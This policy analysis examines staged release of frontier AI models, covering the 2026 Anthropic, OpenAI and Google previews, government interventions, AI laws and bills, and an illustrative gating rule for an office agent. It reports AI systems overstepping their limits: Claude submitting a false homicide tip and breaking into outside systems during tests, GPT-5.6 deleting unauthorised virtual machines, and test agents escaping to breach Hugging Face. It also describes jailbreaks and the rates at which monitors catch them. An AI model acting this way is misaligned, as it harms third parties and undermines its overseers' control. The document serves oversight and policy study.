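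Anthropic said it aimed to give defenders a head start. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. This would bring the programme to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, and each new one had to meet security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic also planned to offer models of similar ability to all its customers once it had developed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

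Automated classifiers monitored the first partners for misuse but did not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation. Leaving requests unblocked makes sense for a security team, which may need the model to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. But the preview therefore did not test how well blocking would work against ordinary users, some of whom would be criminals.

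Anthropic restricted access because testing before the preview had revealed the dangerous ability. When it explained its plans for wider access, it cited partners' security and the need for better safeguards, not a fault that partners had found in the model. The preview is therefore not known to have caught any faults, but this does not make it a failure, because finding them was not its main purpose.

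A head start and a search for failures need different kinds of stages:

| | To find the model's failures | To give defenders time |
|---|---|---|
| Who should go first | People who resemble later users, and testers paid to attack the model | People who maintain important software |
| What to measure | Harm that the model causes or helps to cause | Flaws that defenders have repaired |
| When to widen access | When the record shows that failures are rare or minor enough | When the worst flaws have been repaired, or attackers have an equally capable model anyway |
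| Example of success | The developer corrects dangerous medical advice | A company repairs its web browser before criminals can break into it |

One stage can partly serve both purposes. Security teams may notice that a model deletes files without permission or reports flaws that do not exist, but they are much less likely to find out how it responds to a lonely teenager or a patient asking about medicines.

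Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon combined the two aims. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with advanced cybersecurity skills. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The company said it would collect feedback and improve its safeguards before a broad release. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that Google planned to widen access gradually to trusted partners and was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

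Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Outsiders cannot tell from the short interval whether the preview worked, because Google might have found several faults and fixed them quickly, or found none and released the model unchanged. To credit the preview with catching a fault, they would need to know what the defenders reported and what Google changed as a result.

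Thirteen days is also little time to fix other companies' software. A security team could use Carbon to find a serious flaw in the first week but would still have to write a fix, test it and persuade customers to install it. The head start would have been more useful for flaws in a company's own online service, which it can fix without waiting for customers.

### Harms that went unnoticed in internal tests

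A small release limits how many people a fault can affect, but someone still has to notice the fault. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

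In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

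The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. If it had, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic warned them.

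Haiku 4.5 was already on general sale, so this test was not a stage of its release. The test is still useful evidence about detection because Anthropic controlled it and had the records. Most of the cases in the October report involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by changing its training and by turning off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably detect such behaviour.

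More serious incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, Claude was taking a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

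Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had introduced a later model, Opus 4.8. If it had used the January test as a first stage with a three-month limit, the stage would have ended with no problems found.

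Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. A gate could require a developer to search a stage's records for specified kinds of dangerous action before expanding the release. However, searching for internet access would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, so a developer would need a separate search for each kind of harm it wanted to rule out.

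## The limited releases the US government asked for in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to begin its next release with about 20 approved customers. No law required staged deployment, and an executive order signed that month had described government vetting as voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order |
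| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
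| 8 July | News outlets report that the Commerce Department has cleared GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order

The order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework that AI developers could choose to join. It has three steps:

1. Agencies test a model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
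2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, not necessarily right before the public release. The order provides for a limited stage with partners, but it sets no minimum length for that stage and requires no evidence before the model is released to the public. It also expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval.

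An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the final order "voluntary in form" but noted that it created substantial machinery for reviewing models before release.

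### The binding order to Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in the programme it had set up for Mythos Preview.

On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos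 5*, a law firm's summary, calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

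Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reached a similar view. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models also posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that he told reporters almost nobody in his industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

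Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

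This episode does not count as catching a failure early, because Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak and the government acted only after Fable 5 was open to everyone. If the flaw had been serious, it would have been found late. The episode did show that a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from all its users within hours.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes more sense as staging than as a response to what each model can do, because a few vetted security teams are less likely to misuse a model than the general public is. Four days later the government lifted the controls, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored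 Fable 5 on 1 July, and was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Altman said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

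Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not receive a binding order. But the Commerce Department had taken a rival's newest models off the market 12 days earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business. The staging was therefore mandatory in practice, although the executive order barred the use of its framework to create a mandatory approval system.

The Commerce Department cleared the wider release of GPT-5.6 after CAISI ran more tests. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) gave the release date as Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

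### What changed during the 13-day preview

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company hoped to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse, and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work without too many blocked or delayed requests. The roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name at the time, could use the model through the company's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. The preview could therefore test the model mainly on business and security work.

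OpenAI published a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, at the start of the preview and another at the end. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July.

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond what the user intended | More common than with GPT-5.5, but still rare | Same finding, in the same words |
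| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |
| Outside attempts to break the safeguards | Mentioned without detailed results | Detailed results from the UK government and four private organisations |
| Dangerous cybersecurity cases that the monitoring system flagged in a difficult test | 81.6% | 80.6% |

According to the July card's summary, the model's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This comparison is with earlier models, so it does not show that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. The small fall in the monitoring result does not suggest an improvement either.

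#### A fault known before the preview

GPT-5.6's tendency to exceed its instructions was the most important behavioural problem in either card, and OpenAI knew about it before the first customer had access. The company had replayed past coding sessions with GPT-5.6 in place of the original model, and had monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6. With both methods, it found more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

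In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When the model could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone.

Use by OpenAI's staff was therefore a limited stage that revealed a fault, but it does not count as a catch because the published record does not show that the finding stopped or changed the expansion. OpenAI considered the overall rate low, advised users to supervise the model during long coding tasks, and said reducing the behaviour was a major focus of its research for future models.

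#### New results from outside testers

The July card's most important new findings concern *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many kinds of forbidden requests. In June, OpenAI had described a large automated search for them. Using the best attack from that search, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute then reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing an attack. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Ordinary attackers would probably need longer than the testers, who could see the monitoring system's reasoning and get immediate feedback on what it flagged.

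The four private organisations had begun testing on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed all the problems they found before launch. If they continued until 9 July, 13 of their 36 days of testing fell within the preview. The preview may therefore have helped by giving them more time, but a short delay before any release would have done the same, because they did not need 20 customers to be using the model.

The version OpenAI published at launch already had sections on this outside testing. On 3 August, the company added a description of GPT-Red, an AI system trained to attack other models, and of its tests on GPT-5.6. This addition came more than three weeks after the public release, so it is not evidence of what was found during the preview.

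#### Why the missing results are hard to interpret

OpenAI does not credit the preview customers with any finding in its accounts of the safeguards and the model's unwanted behaviour. Their experience may be reflected in one change, an option described in the July card to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Needless blocking was something OpenAI had wanted to measure. But OpenAI does not attribute the option to customers' feedback, and the option addresses an inconvenience rather than a harm.

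The preview could still have succeeded. Customers may have reported faults that OpenAI fixed without announcing them, especially if the details would have helped attackers. OpenAI kept parts of its internal safeguards report private for that reason. The customers may also have found nothing because they were too few, did not look for faults, or used the model only for tasks it handled well. Even if each customer used the model 1,000 times a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses would probably not occur in a preview of this size.

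OpenAI could narrow the possibilities without revealing any attack methods by publishing how many requests the customers made to GPT-5.6, what share its safeguards blocked, how many of those blocks were mistaken, and how many reported problems led to a change before 9 July. A law could require a similar summary at each gate.

### Disputes over how officials decided

The administration asked for the limited releases because of cybersecurity concerns, which had grown after Anthropic warned that hackers could use its Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed everyone by telling Washington he had created a cyber weapon, but added that there was some truth to the warning.

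OpenAI accepted the preview but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected to officials choosing customers one company at a time. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, as O'Brien reported. The executive order partly addressed her objection by providing for the government to help select trusted partners. But its framework was unfinished when the preview began, so rejected customers could not yet use it to find out what standard applied.

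Anthropic's objection was narrower. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter it received on 12 June did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

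The two cases support this complaint about standards. Fable 5 went offline because of a narrow jailbreak, when no tester had found a universal one. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round. They may have had a good reason to treat the two differently, since Anthropic describes the model underlying Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a successful jailbreak could have been more dangerous. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot judge whether that was the reason.

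Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

On this scale, the Amazon method would score low on the first point if other models can do the same work. A regulator could use such scores to decide in advance which findings should delay a release and which the developer could fix while expansion continued. But companies would then help write the standard for their own models, so independent testers would need to check the scores.

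### Government vetting after July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also offered to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for official tests. These commitments were voluntary, although Anthropic wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

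Google was taking part in the government's voluntary testing when it released Gemini 4 Carbon that autumn, but this does not show that officials asked for the model's 13-day preview or decided when it should end.

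## What AI laws and bills require, and what a mandate must specify

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires companies to release general-purpose models in stages. These laws mostly make companies publish safety plans, assess their models and report serious incidents. Three bills in the US Congress would give the government more control over releases, but they rely more on tests and emergency powers than on evidence from limited use.

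### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 60 lets a company test many kinds of high-risk system on real people before selling them. The company needs an approved plan and usually the participants' informed consent, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last six months, and the company can extend it by six more. Such a trial would be a limited stage of deployment, but it is optional, so a company that meets the Act's other requirements can sell its system throughout the EU from the first day.

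Once a high-risk system is on sale, its maker must monitor its performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

This delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for these models (2025), which comes closest to staged deployment. Its examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring, and holding back a model's weights at first.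 But a company that signs the code can choose other measures instead.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on the same approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

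SB 53 could make staging binding indirectly, because it holds large developers to their own published commitments. If a company's framework promised a limited preview before each general release, skipping the preview could break the law. But the company could end that duty by rewriting its framework. Breaches could also go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

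The state laws would also miss some early warnings, because they count certain events, such as a developer losing control of a model, as reportable incidents only if someone is harmed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm. Reporting near misses matters for staged deployment because a near miss in a small first stage may be the only sign of a failure that would injure people later.

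In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of chatbots that imitate human companions to carry out a safety assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Assessing a service again at that point makes sense because some harms appear only when many people use it. But the draft would not stop the service from growing during the assessment, so a popular chatbot could have several times as many users by the time anyone read the results.

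### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, says the act would set a minimum that states could exceed and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

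Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
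| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Refusal of approval | Blocking orders and emergency halts |

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a requirement in any of the three for a limited release between approval and general release. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

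The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes most fully how such a system might work. A developer must publish a safety report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but publishing at deployment leaves outsiders no time to object. The very largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their precautions at least every six months. A preview as short as GPT-5.6's could begin and end between two assessments, though the organisation must report within seven days if it decides that new information has invalidated its earlier findings.

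The bill's emergency orders come closer to staged deployment. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access, and the order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary could therefore limit a generally released model to a small group of customers until those criteria were met.

However, the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without real human oversight, or a model's escape from control. GPT-4o's flattery would not have met this test, no matter how many people it misled.

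Emergency powers and approvals also place the burden of proof on different parties. A gate holds a model at its current stage until the developer shows that it can safely advance, so a lack of evidence delays the release. Under an emergency order, the model stays available until the government shows that it is dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised on similar grounds a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, arguing that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already is.

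Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would limit one internal use of the model rather than the number of customers. Because the wait would end on a set date, it is not a gate, but Amodei would combine it with outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, who could use the time to look for problems. Even 90 days might be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the January test in which Claude broke into another organisation's systems.

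### The choices a mandate must make

If a law only required companies to "deploy in stages," they could comply by running a one-day preview for ten friendly customers. Whether a limited stage can reveal failures depends on details such as how long it lasts and who takes part.

Coverage usually depends on computing power and company size. The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the regulator raise this threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the bill might not cover it. A trigger based on what a model can do, like the hacking benchmarks in the June 2026 executive order, avoids this problem, but officials then have to test models that may turn out to be exempt.

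The cap should fit the way the system is likely to fail. Limiting the number of uses works for random errors, while limiting locations suits a driverless car that may encounter unfamiliar roads. For an AI agent, the most useful cap may be on autonomy, meaning what it can do without a person's approval. An agent that can only draft payments can do much less damage than one that can send them, and its drafts still show which payments it would have sent.

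Each stage needs a minimum length and a minimum amount of use. A busy preview could reach 100,000 uses in an afternoon, before anyone had time to report a problem, while a little-used one could last three months and produce almost no evidence. If the law is meant to catch a harm that takes weeks to appear, the stage has to last at least that long, or reviewers have to look for an early sign of the harm.

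The regulator and the developer should agree on the pass mark before the stage begins. When the Elevidys trial missed its main goal, the FDA could still point to secondary results and extend the approval. An official can overrule a pass mark set in advance, but has to do so openly and explain the decision.

Regulators' access to the data matters as much as the pass mark. Cruise's regulators had to rely on the company's account of its crash until they obtained the full video. For AI models, the equivalent records are usage logs, which can contain customers' confidential information. Regulators could inspect a random sample of logs, with names removed, on the developer's premises. This would protect customers better than copying every log to a government server.

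A mandate must also specify what happens if the regulator does not respond. Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, a real-world trial is generally considered approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. This prevents an understaffed office from blocking research indefinitely. If the same rule applied between deployment stages, however, a model could advance without anyone having examined its record. A fairer compromise might be to keep the model in its current stage and let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

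It is difficult to define which updates should count. The July bill requires a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not have counted. A better trigger might be a measured change in behaviour. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand requests and repeat part of the stage if the answers differed by more than an agreed amount.

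Finally, permission could lapse unless the developer renews it. This would require someone to review the record after general release, when harms that develop slowly have had time to appear. If regulators are reluctant to end a permission, as they were with Translarna, a milder penalty would be to return the system automatically to the previous stage, with fewer customers or less autonomy.

### A specimen rule for an AI agent

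Suppose a company wants to release an office agent that reads email, edits files and makes payments for small businesses. The regulator worries most about a *serious unauthorised action*, which means deleting data, spending money or disclosing private information without permission. The following rule is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | General access |
|---|---|---|---|
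| Customers | 200, chosen at random from volunteers | 2,000, chosen the same way | No limit |
| Tasks | 50,000 | 1 million | No limit |
| What the agent may do alone | Read and draft | Also make payments of up to $100 and deletions that the customer can undo | Whatever the permission lists |
| Minimum length | 30 days | 60 days | Permission lapses after a year |
| Pass mark | At most 1 serious unauthorised action in 9,500 reviewed tasks | At most 29 found in all the tasks | A review of the year's record |

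In stage 1, a customer must approve every action that has an effect outside the agent. Reviewers check a random sample of tasks and count each serious unauthorised action the agent attempts, even if the customer blocks it, so the stage can reveal dangerous behaviour before it does damage. With 200 customers, the stage has an 87% chance of including at least one with a setup found in only 1 in 100 businesses.

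The pass mark has to stop bad agents without stopping too many good ones. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 before stage 2 begins. By the rule of three, 6,000 reviewed tasks with no failures would be enough. But an agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in the sample and being held back.

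Reviewing 9,500 tasks and allowing one failure works better. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks would average 4.75 failures in the sample, and its chance of having no more than one is:

e^(−4.75) × (1 + 4.75) ≈ 5%

For the agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks, the average is 0.475 failures, and the same formula gives a 92% chance of passing. With the larger sample, the bad agent is just as likely to fail the test, while the good agent's chance of failing it drops from 26% to 8%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need to check 19,000 tasks.

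Stage 2 has too many tasks for people to read, so an automated scan flags payments, deletions and disclosures for reviewers to examine. To measure what the scan misses, the regulator secretly adds 200 known failures. If the scan finds 160 of them, it catches about 80% of such cases. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks would produce about 50 failures in a million tasks, and the scan would find 40 of them on average. It would have less than a 5% chance of finding 29 or fewer, so an agent that passes by staying within that limit probably fails less often than once in 20,000 tasks. The weakness of this method is that the planted failures can represent only the kinds that someone has already imagined.

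The cap on autonomy keeps most of these failures small, so a limit of 29 is less lenient than it may sound. Even if all 50 expected failures were wrong payments, the total loss could not exceed $5,000. But nobody can take back a leaked medical record, so the rule should have a separate trigger that pauses expansion after any serious disclosure until the developer has found and fixed the cause.

Since the random volunteers are unlikely to include attackers, the regulator also pays security researchers to attack the agent throughout both stages, for example by sending it emails with hidden instructions. If the company updates the agent, the new version stays in the current stage until reviewers have checked 9,500 of its tasks, but the company can release urgent security fixes immediately. The whole process would take about four months, including two weeks for the regulator to decide at each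 gate.

### Open weights

The specimen rule depends on the company's ability to pause or withdraw the agent. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back, and it also stops seeing how people use the model.

A developer could still offer the model through its own service before publishing the weights. This would reveal ordinary errors but little about what happens when people remove the safeguards, which they can often do by retraining a downloaded model. Suppose 10,000 people download it and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of removing its safeguards and sharing the result. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and after that, anyone can download the altered version. A stage with few users is therefore poor evidence about this risk.

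Permission to publish a model's weights should therefore depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. The regulator could give testers the weights on secure computers, let them retrain the model for several weeks, and then measure how much it helps with the most dangerous tasks. If the unprotected model adds little to what criminals can already do, publishing it is much less risky. If it adds a great deal, the regulator should refuse permission, however well the model has behaved on the company's own service. Sending the weights to outside researchers is riskier than testing on secure computers because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did within a week.

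The U.S. House of Representatives bill addresses part of this problem. It lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had offered only a hosted service would need a new report, though not permission, before publishing the weights. An emergency order would cover modified versions and would bind anyone who knowingly worked with the developer to evade it. It could not retrieve copies from thousands of strangers, some in other countries, so the power to stop open weights is useful mainly before publication.

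Developers may argue that holding back a model is pointless if others have already published something similar. This was a reasonable argument for releasing the full GPT-2, which several groups had copied. But if developers can release any model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last public one, several small steps can add up to a large increase in danger. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on the day the law took effect, and changing the baseline only after a review.

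### Harm before the first customer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A limit on customers would not have contained the agents, because they had none. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that this kind of incident should not be kept secret. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on another bill introduced in response, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

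Many rules start to apply at release, which is too late for harm from internal use. The July FRONTIER text defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. But the bill's outside assessments must consider risks from internal use, and emergency orders can restrict that use. Large developers must also send the regulator a summary of those risks, normally every three months, as SB 53 already requires in California. Quarterly summaries may help officials see a trend, but agents can cause harm within hours.

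The July bill also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. Such incidents include a loss of control that has not injured anyone, which the state laws leave out. But the deadline does not make developers discover incidents sooner. Anthropic could have reported its January incident within 72 hours of finding it, and the report would still have come seven months after the incident.

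Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. The SAFE AI draft would require this. But examining a model means running it, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an examination. A mandate that required more tests without controlling how companies ran them could create more opportunities for such incidents.

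Internal use therefore needs its own first stage, starting when the developer first runs a new model as an agent. A mandate might allow the developer to run ten agents at a time on computers with no internet connection. An outside engineer would check the isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment, since Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration error that its own staff had missed. Software would search the agents' records every day for escape attempts. The developer would need to show that there had been none, or that it had a convincing fix, before running hundreds of agents or connecting them to its other systems.

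This kind of stage is easier to monitor than a public preview because the developer controls every computer and can keep every record. But it is harder to supervise from outside because no customer or journalist will notice if the developer ignores the limit, so regular inspections and whistleblower protection would matter more here than in later stages.

### Who judges the evidence

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed system of AI oversight, argues that a gate cannot be strong unless CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

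Under the specimen rule, a reviewer who needs ten minutes per task would take about 1,580 hours, or 40 working weeks, to check 9,500 tasks. If five developers each put four models a year through stage 1, the 20 reviews would occupy about 17 people full time. If each model also had a monthly update that required a new review, the regulator would need about another 210 people. Small changes would then either overwhelm the office or pass without a proper check, so a mandate needs a quick way to decide which updates deserve a full review. These rough estimates leave out the experts who would study stage 2, inspect internal tests and defend decisions in court.

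The July FRONTIER text gives little assurance about staffing for the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions, which says that the Commerce Secretary will appoint an under secretary for AI security. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verification organisations, and the criteria for a substantial modification. The bill charges large developers a registration fee, but the fee is set to cover the cost of registering them, not of judging their models.

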